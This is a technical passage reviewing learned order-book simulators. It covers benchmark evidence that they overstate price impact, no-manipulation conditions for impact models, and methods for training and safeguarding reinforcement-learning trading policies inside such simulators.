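As early as 2019, *ABIDES* placed one large market order in each run of a simulator built from hand-written trading programs, and found that larger orders had more impact. The LOB-Impact Benchmark injects whole metaorders into learned generators. Nigmatulin and colleagues tested five neural networks that generate order messages one at a time, on five NASDAQ shares: AMD, Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and EA. The networks had trained on messages from 2022 to 2025 for eight shares, including all of these except EA, and were tested on data from January 2026.

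Each run proceeds as follows.

1. The generator reads a window of recorded messages.
2. The benchmark inserts a market order of the median size for that share, between 17 and 31 shares.
3. The generator produces several hundred messages, and the benchmark inserts the next order. The spacing makes the injected orders 10% of all market orders. A metaorder of 100 child orders takes between 12,000 and 73,000 messages, depending on the share.
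4. The benchmark repeats the run with sales and calculates $I = \tfrac12(I_{\text{buy}} - I_{\text{sell}})$. A drift that is the same in both runs cancels.
5. It repeats the runs "blind". The injected orders still fill in the matching engine, but the generator's inputs leave them out.

A blind run contains only the mechanical impact of removing shares from the book. The additional impact in the normal run is the generator's reaction, which earlier tests of this kind did not isolate. To measure how the price recovers, the benchmark injects a shorter metaorder of ten child orders, then tracks the price for ten times as long as the execution took. Each test uses 1,024 rollouts in each direction, spread over 20 trading days.

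The researchers checked the method before relying on it. They detected no impact law in replayed data, which can't react to orders, or in 500 trials with no effect present. When they added impact laws with exponents between 0.5 and 1 to recorded data, the method underestimated the exponents by at most 0.11.

The results for AMD are typical. The three rules in the table are controls that add a hand-written price response to replayed data.

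| AMD | Exponent | Amplitude $Y$ | Impact at end, share of peak | Normal ÷ blind peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real metaorders | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | about one half | – |
| Rule with permanent impact | 0.81 | 1.46 | 0.95 | – |
| Rule with power-law fading | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.89 | – |
| Rule with exponential fading | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.81 | – |
| S5-120M | 0.66 | 2.24 | 1.19 | 21 |
| S5-4k | 0.79 | 4.00 | 1.15 | 26 |
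| Mamba3 | 0.87 | 7.65 | 1.16 | 9.5 |
| Mamba3-4k | 0.93 | 8.38 | 1.36 | 5.0 |
| GDN | 0.90 | 8.57 | 0.88 | 12 |

The injected orders had a measurable impact in all 25 pairs of a generator and a share. The peak impact was at least three times the blind peak in every pair, and more than ten times the blind peak in 16 of them. The networks had therefore learned to react to orders, even though they were trained only to predict the next message.

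However, the simulated market reacts too strongly. The exponents ranged from 0.63 to 1.21, and every 95% interval excluded 0.5. On AMD, the amplitude was 4 to 17 times the real one, and 100 small purchases moved the price by 17 to 70 basis points, compared with at most 11 for any control. On EA, the only share not in the training data, the amplitude was 12 to 50 times the real one. A policy that trades a share the generator wasn't trained on may therefore learn from very inaccurate trading costs.

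No generator showed a credible recovery. On AMD, four of the five prices ended higher than they were when the purchases stopped. GDN's price impact fell back to 88% of its peak, but its price also drifted down by 127 ticks in a run without injected orders, so the fall may be drift rather than recovery.

The evidence on recovery is weaker than the evidence on size. Because the child orders are so far apart, most of the fading happens between them. On AMD, the rule with power-law fading still ended at 89% of its peak, close to the 95% for permanent impact. The power-law rule also failed the benchmark's recovery test on all three shares where the test was conclusive. On Nvidia, GDN met the test's conditions for level and slope and failed only because of its drift. But low sensitivity in the test wouldn't explain why the price ended above its earlier peak in most of the 25 pairs.

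Nigmatulin and colleagues used one child-order size, one trading rate, only market orders, and one month of data from one exchange. They note that the exponent falls as a metaorder gets longer, so a different length would give a different exponent. All five generators are recurrent networks from related families, and the benchmark didn't cover the World Agent, MarS, TradeFM or M3. The results are strong evidence against training an execution policy in these five generators, and a good reason to test any other simulator before using it.

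Ordinary realism scores would not have revealed the problem. Nigmatulin and colleagues also scored each model with LOB-Bench, which compares the statistics of generated and recorded messages. On AMD, Mamba3 matched the recorded messages better than S5-120M did, but its impact was more than three times as large and its exponent was further from 0.5. Across all the models, the correlation between the realism ranking and the ranking by distance from 0.5 ranged from +0.54 on Google to −0.71 on Microsoft. In the extreme case, replay, the messages are real but do not react to the agent's orders at all.

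### Possible causes and better results

Nigmatulin and colleagues suspect that the generated traders don't refill the book enough after each purchase, because the networks' memory is too short to retain the price from before the metaorder. *Order Splitting and Liquidity Replenishment Are Jointly Necessary for the Square-Root Law* (2026) supports the first part with a market of simple hand-written traders. The part about memory remains untested. Two of the five networks read 4,000 messages instead of 500 and did no better, but even 4,000 is only a tenth of the roughly 40,000 messages that a metaorder in AMD lasts.

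The follow-up purchases described earlier could produce the same pattern. If the generator treats the injected orders as part of an unfinished metaorder, it will keep generating purchases after the agent stops, and the price will keep rising. More memory might not fix this. A developer could check by counting the generated purchases and sales after the last injected order in both the normal and blind runs. Excess purchases in the normal run would suggest this cause, while a lack of new sell orders would suggest poor refilling.

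Bodor and Carlier (2025) report a more favourable result in *Deep Learning Meets Queue-Reactive*. They fitted a small neural network to three months of trading in German government bond futures. The network predicts how often each type of order arrives at each price, given the state of the order book. They then bought in ten equal steps over five minutes in the simulator. The peak impact grew with the order's size to the power 0.55, and about 20% of it faded within ten minutes. When they removed the inputs that measure the recent imbalance between purchases and sales, the impact rose in a straight line and did not fade. This fits the view that memory matters, since those inputs cover up to 15 minutes.

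However, part of the square-root shape may come from the formula for those inputs. Each one is the volume bought minus the volume sold, divided by the total volume. Suppose other traders buy 2,000 contracts and sell 2,000 in five minutes, which is about the normal volume in this market. If the agent buys another 2,000, the imbalance is 2,000/6,000, or 0.33. If it buys 8,000, the imbalance is 8,000/12,000, or 0.67. Quadrupling the order therefore doubles the input, whatever the data contain about large orders. The data contain very little about them. An order equal to the normal volume is made as ten purchases of 400 contracts, while more than 99.9% of recorded orders were for fewer than 200.

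Other simulators have also passed tests of the shape of price impact. Nigmatulin and colleagues report that MarS showed a square-root response to evenly spaced purchases. Zhang and colleagues claim a square-root law for M3, and *When AI Trading Agents Compete* (2025) found square-root growth and later decay in its order-book simulator. But Nigmatulin and colleagues point out that neither the MarS test nor Bodor and Carlier's separated the model's reaction from the mechanical impact. A square-root shape also doesn't show that the amplitude is right, and a policy needs the right amplitude to decide how much to trade.

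*MarS* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a control feature that generates several versions of the next minute of trading and keeps the one closest to a scenario the user has requested. After a large purchase, this could pull the price back towards the scenario and hide some of the purchase's impact, so a developer should test impact with the feature switched off.

M3 would be the most useful model to test next. Its trained weights and the benchmark are both public, and the benchmark accepts any generator of order messages. The main obstacle is data, because M3 was trained on Chinese shares and the benchmark requires recorded messages in a format used for NASDAQ.

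### What a wrong impact costs

Suppose a trader expects a share to rise by $a$ for reasons unrelated to its own trades, and buys $q$ shares. Under the square-root law, the average cost per share grows with $\sqrt{q}$, so the expected profit is

$$aq - c\,q^{1.5}.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best size, $q^* = (2a/3c)^2$. At that size, impact removes two-thirds of the expected gain, leaving a profit of $aq^*/3$.

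If the simulator multiplies the true cost coefficient $c$ by $k$, the trained policy buys $q^*/k^2$ shares. In the real market it earns

$$\frac{aq^*}{k^2}\left(1 - \frac{2}{3k}\right).$$

| Simulator's cost coefficient | Size traded | Simulated profit | Real profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c/2$ | $4q^*$ | $\tfrac43\,aq^*$ | $-\tfrac43\,aq^*$ |
| $2c/3$ | $2.25q^*$ | $\tfrac34\,aq^*$ | 0 |
| $c$ | $q^*$ | $\tfrac13\,aq^*$ | $\tfrac13\,aq^*$ |
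| $4c$ | $q^*/16$ | $\tfrac1{48}\,aq^*$ | $\tfrac5{96}\,aq^*$ |

Suppose a share costs $100, with daily volatility of 2%, daily volume of 10 million shares and $Y = 0.5$. During a steady purchase, the average impact is two-thirds of the peak. If the price is expected to rise by $0.10, the most profitable trade is 100,000 shares, which earns $3,333. If the simulator halves the impact cost, the policy buys 400,000 shares, which earns $13,333 in the simulator but loses $13,333 in the real market. If the simulator quadruples the cost, the policy buys only 6,250 shares and earns $521 in the real market.

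Understating the cost by a third is therefore enough to eliminate the profit, while overstating it never causes a loss. A developer who is unsure of the amplitude should choose a value at the high end of the plausible range. The five generators overstate the amplitude, which is the safer error, but by so much that a policy trained in them would hardly trade. If the amplitude were 17 times too high and the exponent were right, the policy would buy about 1/289 of the best size.

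Errors in how the simulated price recovers after a trade matter more for an execution policy, because it has to complete the whole order and can't choose to trade less. Suppose each of two purchases pushes the price up by 1, and half of a push fades within an hour. The policy pays 1 extra on the second purchase if it buys immediately, but only 0.5 extra if it waits an hour. In a simulator without recovery, it pays 1 extra either way. Waiting then only adds the risk that the price will move, so the policy learns to trade too quickly. Nigmatulin and colleagues warn that this kind of schedule would do badly in a real order book.

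### Round trips that should lose money

A simulator can give every order a plausible price impact and still allow the agent to manipulate the price. Suppose an order for $q$ shares permanently moves the price by $\sqrt{q}$ and fills at the new price, with prices measured from the starting level. The agent buys one share 16 times. Each purchase raises the price by 1, so the shares cost 1 + 2 + … + 16 = 136. It then sells all 16 in one order. The price falls by $\sqrt{16} = 4$, from 16 to 12, and the sale brings in 16 × 12 = 192. The agent ends with no shares and a profit of 56, made without any forecast. The price is still 12 above its starting level, and the agent can repeat the trade as often as the simulator allows.

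Applying the square-root law to each order separately is a mistake because, in real markets, the law describes the whole metaorder. Sixteen one-share purchases in a row therefore move the price about as much as one metaorder of 16 shares.

Huberman and Stanzl showed in 2004 that if impact is permanent and does not change over time, it must be proportional to order size. Otherwise, some sequence of trades that ends with no position makes money on average. With linear impact in the example, selling 16 shares pushes the price back down by 16. The agent therefore sells at the starting price and loses the 136 it paid above that price. *TT-DAC-PS*, by Zaznov, Badii and colleagues (2026), cites this condition and trains its execution policy with linear permanent impact.

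Gatheral extended the analysis in 2010 to impact that fades. Suppose a trader buys at a constant rate $v$, the pressure on the price is proportional to $v^{b}$, and the resulting push fades as $\tau^{-g}$ after a time $\tau$. Buying $Q$ shares over a time $T$ then costs an amount proportional to

$$Q^{1+b}\,T^{\,1-b-g}.$$

If $b + g < 1$, trading faster costs less, and an almost instantaneous trade is nearly free. The agent can then push the price up with slow purchases and sell quickly and cheaply, as in the example, where $b = 0.5$ and $g = 0$. Gatheral's condition is therefore $b + g \ge 1$. With a square-root response, the push has to fade at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{\tau}$. At exactly that rate, the cost doesn't depend on the duration, which agrees with the finding of Maitrier and colleagues that peak impact depends only on the volume traded. The condition is necessary to rule out manipulation,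 but not sufficient.

The trick loses money when each push fades, because the early purchases no longer support the price when the agent sells. If the pushes in the example fade as $1/\sqrt{k}$, as in the earlier sum, the 16 purchases cost 68.8, because the price reaches only 6.7. One step later the price has fallen to 5.9, and the sale pushes it down by 4, to 1.9. The agent receives 16 × 1.9 = 30.5 and loses about 38.

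The LOB-Impact Benchmark doesn't test for manipulation, because all its child orders for a given share have roughly the same size. Such a test is important for simulators like TradeFM, whose simulated traders can't react to the full size of a very large order. If the impact of small purchases also doesn't fade, the simulator meets both conditions of the example. The mechanical impact of a huge sale limits the profit from manipulation, but only if the simulated book isn't too deep and doesn't refill too quickly.

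A developer can test for this by running round trips at several sizes and speeds, such as many small purchases followed by one large sale, and the reverse. None should make money on average after costs. The no-position agent from the previous section can search for less obvious profitable sequences, although reweighting the paths won't remove the ones it finds. A policy that learns such a sequence is also a legal risk, since deliberately moving prices this way is illegal in most large markets.

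If a simulator fails these tests, the developer can run it permanently in the benchmark's blind mode and add an explicit impact rule with fading. The generated messages then provide the background market, while the rule determines how it reacts to the agent. On AMD, the hand-written rules gave amplitudes between 0.96 and 1.46, still too high but much closer to real markets than those from any of the five generators. The developer can also choose the rule's coefficients to satisfy Gatheral's condition. However, a fixed rule gives the same reaction in a calm market and in a crisis, unless the developer has enough data to estimate how the reaction changes.

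## Training the policy inside the simulator

Once the simulator has passed these checks, the developer can train a policy in it. The training loop is short, but several ordinary choices make it easier for the policy to exploit the simulator's errors. Suppose the agent has to buy 5,000 shares in two minutes.

1. Draw a starting state. The developer picks a random moment from the recorded data and loads the order book and recent messages from that moment. The agent starts with 5,000 shares to buy and 120 seconds left. Starting from the simulator's own output instead can put the agent in states that never occur in the market.

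2. Show the policy its observation. The policy should receive only what it will have in live trading, such as the book, recent trades, and the shares and time left, with a realistic delay. If it also receives the simulator's hidden variables, it can learn to predict the simulator instead of the market. A summary of recent trades that accidentally includes the next trade has a similar effect.

3. Roll forward. The policy orders, say, 500 shares, the matching engine fills the order, and the simulator generates messages until the next decision. If the simulator always picks the most likely message instead of drawing one at random, the policy can rely on an exact sequence of events, as it did in the Doom experiment.

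4. Charge costs. The agent pays the prices of the orders it trades against, plus fees, and buys any remaining shares with a market order at the end. Filling orders at the mid-price invites exploitation, especially when the aim is profit. If the spread is 2 basis points and the policy can predict a rise of 0.5, each purchase gains 0.5 at the mid-price. In the real market it loses 0.5 after paying half the spread, before the cost of selling again.

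5. Update the policy, using the results of many rollouts.

6. Repeat with new starting states and new random numbers. If the developer reuses the same simulated paths, the policy can memorise them. Keeping the version with the highest simulated profit also favours versions that the simulator overestimates.

### Three ways to update the policy

Deep hedging calculates how the result of each rollout would change if the policy's holdings changed slightly. In the first hedging example, the bank held half a share while the price rose from 100 to 104, then raised its holding to 0.8. Per share, a slightly larger initial holding would have earned 4.00 more, added 0.10 in trading costs at the start and saved 0.104 on the next purchase, so the derivative is 4.004. On the path where the price fell to 96, the derivative is −4.196. The risk measure determines how much each path counts, and the chain rule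 turns the weighted average of these derivatives into a change in the network's weights.

This calculation differentiates the profit formula but not the simulator, because the simulated prices don't depend on the bank's holdings. If the simulator responds to the agent, the developer has to differentiate the simulator too, which is difficult in an order-level simulator because the messages are discrete.

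Even in a smooth simulator, derivatives can become very large over long rollouts. If each step multiplies a small change by 1.1, the change grows almost 14,000-fold in 100 steps. *Double Horizon Model-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) therefore uses long rollouts to find the states a policy will visit and short ones to calculate derivatives. The derivatives can also be inaccurate, because fitting a simulator to recorded prices constrains its predictions much more than their derivatives. A simulator can predict the next price well and still be wrong about how the price changes when an order grows by ten shares. Such errors affect the policy directly because training uses these derivatives to update it.

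Policy-gradient methods need no derivatives of the simulator. The policy chooses actions at random, and training makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected:

$$\nabla J = E\Big[\sum_t A_t\, \nabla \ln \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

Here $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability of the chosen action. The advantage $A_t$ is the result after that action minus the result expected from that state. A second network, the critic, usually estimates the expected result. These methods work with any simulator that can generate samples, including an order-level one.

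The disadvantage of the policy-gradient estimate is its noise. Suppose a policy draws its holding from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1, trades for one step without costs, and can't predict the price. Its policy-gradient estimate then has 28 times the variance of the deep-hedging estimate, so it needs 28 times as many rollouts for the same precision.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method, removes the benefit of changing the policy too far in one update. With the usual limit of 20%, raising an action's probability from 10% to more than 12% brings no further gain in the training objective. This makes training more stable, but it doesn't prevent the policy from exploiting the simulator over a long training run, because nine such updates can still raise the probability above 50%.

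*When AI Trading Agents Compete* uses PPO to train a market maker, a trader that continuously offers to buy and sell. One network decides when to act and another what to do. To reduce noise, the paper adds self-imitation learning, in which the policy also learns to repeat its most successful past actions. If the simulator is faulty, some of those successes will come from the simulator's errors, so a developer should inspect the best rollouts before letting the policy imitate them.

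The Dreamer systems train the policy in a latent space, a compressed representation of what the agent observes. The simulator predicts the next compressed state instead of a full image or order book, and the policy takes that state as its input. A trading firm can use this approach safely only if it can calculate the same compressed state from live data.

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, which was trained in conditions closer to a trading firm's than earlier versions were. It learned from a fixed set of recordings, 2,541 hours of people playing the video game Minecraft. The simulator first learned to predict the video. The agent then learned to imitate the players and predict rewards. Finally, it improved its policy on imagined rollouts that started from recorded situations. In 1,000 test games of an hour each, it made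 an iron pickaxe in 29%, compared with 11% for the strongest imitation agent tested, which was built on a vision-language model. It found diamonds in 0.7% of the games, which no earlier agent had done using only recorded data.

Several of Dreamer 4's training choices limit how much the policy exploits the simulator's errors. A penalty keeps the policy close to the one that imitates human players. Hafner and colleagues also fit the simulator to randomly chosen recordings rather than the successful ones they used for imitation, because a simulator fitted to successes would generate overly optimistic outcomes. A trading firm's simulator would have the same bias if the firm fitted it mainly to periods when its strategy made money.

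Dreamer 4's policy updates use only the sign of the advantage, so a huge false profit counts no more than a small one. This is less suitable for hedging, because a crash also counts no more than an ordinary loss.

Minecraft is also easier to learn than a market in that its rules never change and the same events recur over thousands of hours of play.

### Short rollouts from real states

*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced model-based policy optimization (MBPO), which limits the length of each simulated run. The agent acts in the real environment and stores each step. The algorithm then picks stored states at random and runs the current policy from each for $k$ simulated steps. The policy and its critic train on these branched rollouts, with 20 to 40 updates for each real step, and the critic estimates the rewards beyond step $k$. The simulator consists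 of several networks trained on different samples of the data. The algorithm picks one at random for each prediction, which makes it harder for the policy to rely on any single network's errors.

In the tests, a physics program served as the real environment. On a four-legged robot task, MBPO took 300,000 real steps to reach the performance that soft actor-critic (SAC) reached in 3 million. SAC is the same learning method without a learned simulator. On a one-legged hopping task, the best schedule raised $k$ from 1 to 15 during training, but single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse than short ones, and rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate for the policy to learn.

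Janner and colleagues also derive a bound that shows the trade-off in choosing $k$. Let $\epsilon_\pi$ be the largest difference in action probabilities between the current policy and the one that collected the data, and $\epsilon_m$ the simulator's one-step error under the current policy. With two of their terms combined, the simulated value exceeds the real value by at most

$$\frac{2r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\left[\frac{\gamma^k \epsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma} + k\,\epsilon_m\right],$$

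where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. The first term arises because each rollout starts from a state that the old policy reached, and it shrinks as $k$ grows. The second is the simulator's error, which grows with each simulated step. Adding a step to a rollout of length $k$ reduces the first term by $\gamma^k\epsilon_\pi$ and increases the second by $\epsilon_m$. Longer rollouts therefore help as long as $\gamma^k\epsilon_\pi > \epsilon_m$.

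With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\epsilon_\pi = 0.10$ and $\epsilon_m = 0.09$, the best length is 11 steps. If $\epsilon_m$ falls to 0.05, the best length rises to 69. These lengths are only a rough guide, because the bound allows an overstatement of about 1,690 in the second case, even though no policy can earn more than 100. The bound also ignores errors in the critic.

A developer usually knows the simulator's error only for states that the old policy visited. Without further evidence, Janner and colleagues have to replace $\epsilon_m$ with $\epsilon_m + 2\epsilon_\pi$. This is always larger than $\epsilon_\pi$, so under the bound, the best choice is not to use the simulator at all. They justify short rollouts by measuring how the error grew as the policy changed. It grew more slowly when the simulator had more training data.

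On the hopping task, MBPO's policy showed little sign of exploiting the simulator's errors. Simulated and real returns were highly correlated, and across all tasks the simulator tended to underestimate the real return. These results are encouraging, but MBPO, like Dyna, kept collecting real steps with the current policy and refitting the simulator to them, which isn't possible with a fixed market record.

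Later work has kept the basic design. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, says that training often uses 5 to 20 times as many simulated steps as real ones, but that the real steps remain essential. *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps the branching but ends each rollout when its accumulated error becomes too large, instead of after a fixed number of steps.

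Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL*, show that short rollouts aren't enough on their own. In their earlier tests on another set of simulated robots, MBPO did no better than a random policy on 7 of 15 tasks, even with single-step rollouts. Two versions of MBPO that filter, penalise or reject uncertain predictions failed in the same way. They found two causes for MBPO's failures. The simulator learned rewards and next states together, and because the two had different scales, it predicted rewards close to zero. It also predicted the change in each state instead of the next state itself, which made its predictions noisy on these tasks. After they fixed both problems, MBPO beat SAC on five of the seven tasks.

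A trading developer can avoid the first problem by calculating the reward from prices, positions and costs instead of learning it. The second fix is harder to adopt because price levels drift outside their recorded range, so a market simulator usually has to predict price changes instead.

### Why branching suits execution better than long hedges

A single rollout that starts from a real order book can cover an entire two-minute order, including the final purchase, so the critic doesn't have to estimate any value beyond the end of the rollout. A year of order-book data also provides plenty of starting points. But two minutes of trading can require hundreds of simulated steps, one for each message, so the developer still has to check the simulator's accuracy over the full two minutes.

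Starting rollouts in the middle of an order makes them shorter, but the starting prices then leave out the impact of the agent's earlier trades. Suppose the agent is supposed to have already bought 3,000 of its 5,000 shares. The recorded book doesn't include those purchases, so its prices are too low. A policy trained from such states will learn that early purchases don't make later ones more expensive, and it will buy too quickly. The developer should either start each rollout at the beginning of the order or add the missing impact to the starting prices.

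For a hedge that lasts 60 days, a five-day rollout ends long before the option pays out. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes branching as trusting the model only over short windows around states the agent has visited, while the critic handles longer-term effects. But this critic learns mostly from simulated steps, so a false drift of 0.02% a day in the simulator still adds up to 1.2% over 60 days, whether the policy trains on one long rollout or the critic links twelve short ones. Branching prevents errors that arise when a rollout reaches unrealistic states, but not errors that are present every day. It also doesn't extend the safe horizon described earlier, because that depends on how far ahead rewards count.

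Branching is still somewhat useful for hedging, since every recorded day can serve as a starting state. In a price-path simulator, the developer can also combine any recorded market state with any holding, because the holding doesn't affect prices. Daily rewards based on the option's market value, as in *Deep Bellman Hedging*, leave less for the critic to estimate but make the policy depend more on the simulated option prices.

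### The cost of new market data

The usual way to correct a simulator is to run the current policy in the real environment, add the results to the data and refit. MBPO used 300,000 real steps, which would take an agent that hedges once a day about 1,200 years. If the agent's trades don't move prices, the developer also learns nothing new about the market by running it, because they would see the same prices anyway. They can refit the simulator as new data comes in, but they can't make the data come in faster.

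For an execution agent, new data arrives faster but costs money. An agent that decides every five seconds makes 24 decisions in a two-minute order, so 300,000 steps require 12,500 orders. If each order is worth $500,000 and the half-trained policy costs 1 basis point more than the broker's existing program, the data costs $625,000. *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* points out that recorded data is not a full substitute, because the other traders in it can't adjust to the agent.

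A broker could reduce the cost by using the policy for only a small share of its orders and keeping those orders small. But the data would then contain few large orders, which the simulator has the least data on.

### Two trading agents trained in learned simulators

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Predictions and Control for Limit Order Books*, trained a trading agent entirely inside a latent market model. The team, from J.P. Morgan and the University of Delaware, used data on one Hong Kong share. They trained and validated on 61 days from January to March 2018, which contained about 6 million transitions, and tested on 19 days from April.

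The simulator has three parts. An autoencoder compresses 40 consecutive snapshots of the order book, about seven seconds of trading, from 480 numbers to a state of 16. A recurrent network takes ten of these states and the trades made in them, then predicts a probability distribution for the next state. A third network predicts the change in the mid-price, which the simulator multiplies by the agent's position to get the reward. The agent can buy or sell up to 1,000 shares at a time, in steps of 100, and each training rollout covers about an hour.

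Wei and colleagues trained agents with three standard algorithms and tested them for about half an hour on each of four random days in April. They report that the agent beat the average results of two benchmarks by roughly 10% to 30%. One benchmark followed recent price moves, and the other used a neural network to predict the next move. The agent did worse in markets that moved up and down without a trend, which made up only about 16% of the training data. On five random days, they ran the same policy in the simulator and on the recorded data, and judged its performance on the recorded data acceptable.

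The test covers little more than two hours of trading. Because it replays recorded data, it also can't show whether the simulator learned how the market responds to orders. The simulator treated each recorded trade as if the agent had made it, so past traders' motives can distort the response it learned, as described in the previous section.

The most serious omission is the cost of the spread, which the agent avoids by trading at the mid-price. In the paper's example order book, the best prices are 408.0 and 408.3, so a real trade would cost 3.7 basis points more. The fee is "2% of PnL per quantity unit", so it depends on profit instead of the value traded and does little to discourage frequent trading. Leaving out the spread may also explain why the agent came close to a benchmark that knew the next state in advance, since some price moves over a few seconds are predictable but often too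 small to cover the spread. The experiment shows that a policy can learn to predict short-term price moves inside a learned simulator, but not that it can make money from them.

*An Interactive Simulation Framework by Ensemble Imitation Learning Agents* (Zhang and Yu, 2026) describes a simulator that is meant to respond to the agent. Zhang and Yu used minute-by-minute prices from 2019 to 2024 for QQQ, a fund that tracks the NASDAQ-100 index. They divided the history into rising, falling and sideways periods and trained ten neural networks, each on a different period, to imitate a trader with perfect foresight. Another network, trained to match real prices, combines the ten networks' actions into a price change. The agent's orders then join those of the ten networks, with a fee of 0.5%. The agent's reward is the change in its portfolio's value over the last 230 minutes.

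The evaluation compared the trained policy with three baselines on 12 periods of recorded prices. One baseline simply held the fund, and the other two were a reinforcement learning agent and an imitation agent, both trained on the recorded data.

| Average over 12 tests | Trained in simulator | Holding the fund | Trained on recorded data | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return | 1.98% | 0.96% | 0.97% | −0.64% |
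| Largest fall from a peak | 4.97% | 9.11% | 9.11% | 2.98% |
| Sharpe ratio, as reported | 0.00077 | −0.00063 | −0.00063 | 0.00438 |
| Return in rising markets | 12.24% | 18.64% | 18.64% | 0.91% |
| Return in falling markets | −6.63% | −14.19% | −14.19% | −1.25% |

Zhang and Yu claim that their policy has the best risk-adjusted returns, but the imitation agent had a higher Sharpe ratio and a smaller maximum drawdown. The agent trained on recorded data is also a weak baseline, since its results are almost identical to those from holding the fund.

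Much of the policy's lower risk comes from holding less of the fund. Keeping 62% of capital in the fund and the rest in cash would have given the same volatility as the policy, with an average return of about 0.6% and a largest fall of about 5.6%. The policy returned about 1.4 percentage points more than that, but this advantage could be luck, given only 12 tests and the large differences between rising and falling markets.

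The results also don't show that the simulator's response to orders helped. The tests replay recorded prices, and Zhang and Yu did not train a comparison agent with the response switched off. The training data doesn't show how prices would have moved if an eleventh trader had joined the ten. Those ten are also not very active. When Zhang and Yu ran them on about 40,000 minutes of new data, each starting with a million dollars, the best gained $81 and the worst lost $89.

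### Planning at decision time

A firm can also use a market model after training, just before each trade. *Plan Before You Trade* (Go, Deb and Banerjee, 2026) starts with a policy already trained on recorded prices. Each day, a separate model forecasts the next 50 days of prices, and the method generates several variations of the forecast with realistic errors. It then adjusts the policy's weights to improve profit on those paths, with a penalty for downside risk. The policy makes one trade, and the process repeats the next day with real prices. The method assumes the trades don't move prices, so it can calculate profits and costs exactly, as deep hedging does.

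Go and colleagues tested five reinforcement learning algorithms on 28 shares from the Dow Jones index and on 22 currency pairs, in each year from 2023 to 2025. Adjusting the policy raised the return in 28 of the 30 comparisons and the Sharpe ratio in 27. The table shows the average yearly results for shares, after trading costs of 0.1%.

| Algorithm | Return, fixed policy | Return, adjusted policy | Largest fall, fixed | Largest fall, adjusted |
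|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 13.4% | 23.6% | 9.9% | 12.4% |
| SAC | 13.8% | 16.0% | 9.8% | 9.9% |
| A2C | 13.7% | 27.2% | 9.8% | 10.6% |
| TD3 | 12.9% | 36.3% | 11.5% | 14.2% |
| DDPG | 10.8% | 36.2% | 11.4% | 13.0% |
| Buying and holding | 14.7% | – | 10.0% | – |

The gains for currencies were much smaller. With PPO, for example, the return rose from 1.1% to 1.3%. The 30 comparisons are also not independent, because they cover only six combinations of market and year. They use one forecasting method for shares and another for currencies, so one lucky set of forecasts could improve the results of all five algorithms.

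Go and colleagues also gave the same forecasts to two standard portfolio optimisers. On shares, these returned 9.0% and 6.3%, less than buying and holding, and on currencies they stayed almost entirely in cash. The optimisers probably did poorly on shares because they act fully on every forecast, including its errors, while a few small adjustments to a trained policy follow the forecast only partly. Consistent with this, larger adjustments helped when the forecasts were informative and hurt when they were weak.

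In another test, Go and colleagues used real future prices to create forecasts of a chosen quality. When the forecasts explained 5% of the variation in price changes, the Sharpe ratio improved in all 15 comparisons in each market. Real forecasts rarely reach that level. In earlier research they cite, forecasts often explained less than 1% of the variation at monthly horizons.

Planning has a clear advantage over training a fixed policy in a simulator because every plan starts from real prices and the agent carries out only the plan's first trade. An error late in the simulated path matters only if it changes that trade. But this method keeps the adjusted weights for the next day, so a run of bad forecasts can gradually damage the policy.

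Planning would be much slower with an order-level simulator, because evaluating each plan requires generating many messages. *Dream-MPC* starts from a trained policy's suggestions and improves them with derivatives, which takes 15 model evaluations per decision, compared with 9,216 for the sampling method it replaces. This use of derivatives doesn't carry over directly to a simulator that generates discrete messages, so an execution agent might instead have to simulate a few candidate orders and compare the results.

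## Limiting the harm from errors that remain

A simulator that passes the earlier checks still contains errors, because no check covers every state and every order. A developer can limit what the policy gains from these errors by training it in several simulators, penalising it for relying on uncertain predictions, training it against an adversary, or varying the simulator's parameters. These defences often make the policy more cautious, which can reduce its profit in the real market.

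### Training in several simulators

An ensemble is a group of simulators of the same environment. In *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* (ME-TRPO), Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018) showed why one simulator may not be enough. When they trained a policy for a swimming robot in a single neural simulator, its simulated performance kept rising while its real performance fell.

1. Run the current policy in the real environment and record a few thousand steps.
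2. Fit several neural networks to all the data collected so far.
3. Generate rollouts, picking one network at random to predict each step, and update the policy.
4. After every five updates, test the policy in each network separately. Continue while it improves in more than 70% of them, then return to step 1.

On six simulated robots, ME-TRPO needed about a hundredth of the real data to match standard methods that don't use a simulator. Its performance kept improving as the ensemble grew from one network to 5, 10 and 20. PETS, another method from 2018, uses its ensemble to plan actions, according to *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Ensemble Exploration and Exploitation* (2021).

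ME-TRPO's networks learn from the same data and differ only in their initial weights and the order of their training examples. They extrapolate differently where data is scarce, so a policy can't easily exploit all of them at once. But they share any error that comes from the data itself. If ten years of prices happen to show a drift of 6.3% when the true drift is zero, every network will learn a drift close to 6.3%. ME-TRPO corrects such errors by collecting new data, which isn't possible with a fixed market record.

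A developer can create more disagreement by fitting each simulator to a resampled history, made by drawing blocks of the record at random with replacement. In the drift example, the ten resampled drifts would then vary around 6.3% with a standard deviation of about 6.3%. How much this helps depends on how training uses the simulators:

- If it picks a new simulator for every step, as ME-TRPO does, the high and low drifts average out within each rollout. The policy still puts 79% of capital into the share.
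- If it keeps one simulator for a whole year-long rollout, the uncertainty about drift adds to the variance of the yearly result. The holding falls only to 72%.
- If the policy has to do well in the worst of the ten simulators, it will usually hold nothing, because about one resampled drift in six is negative.

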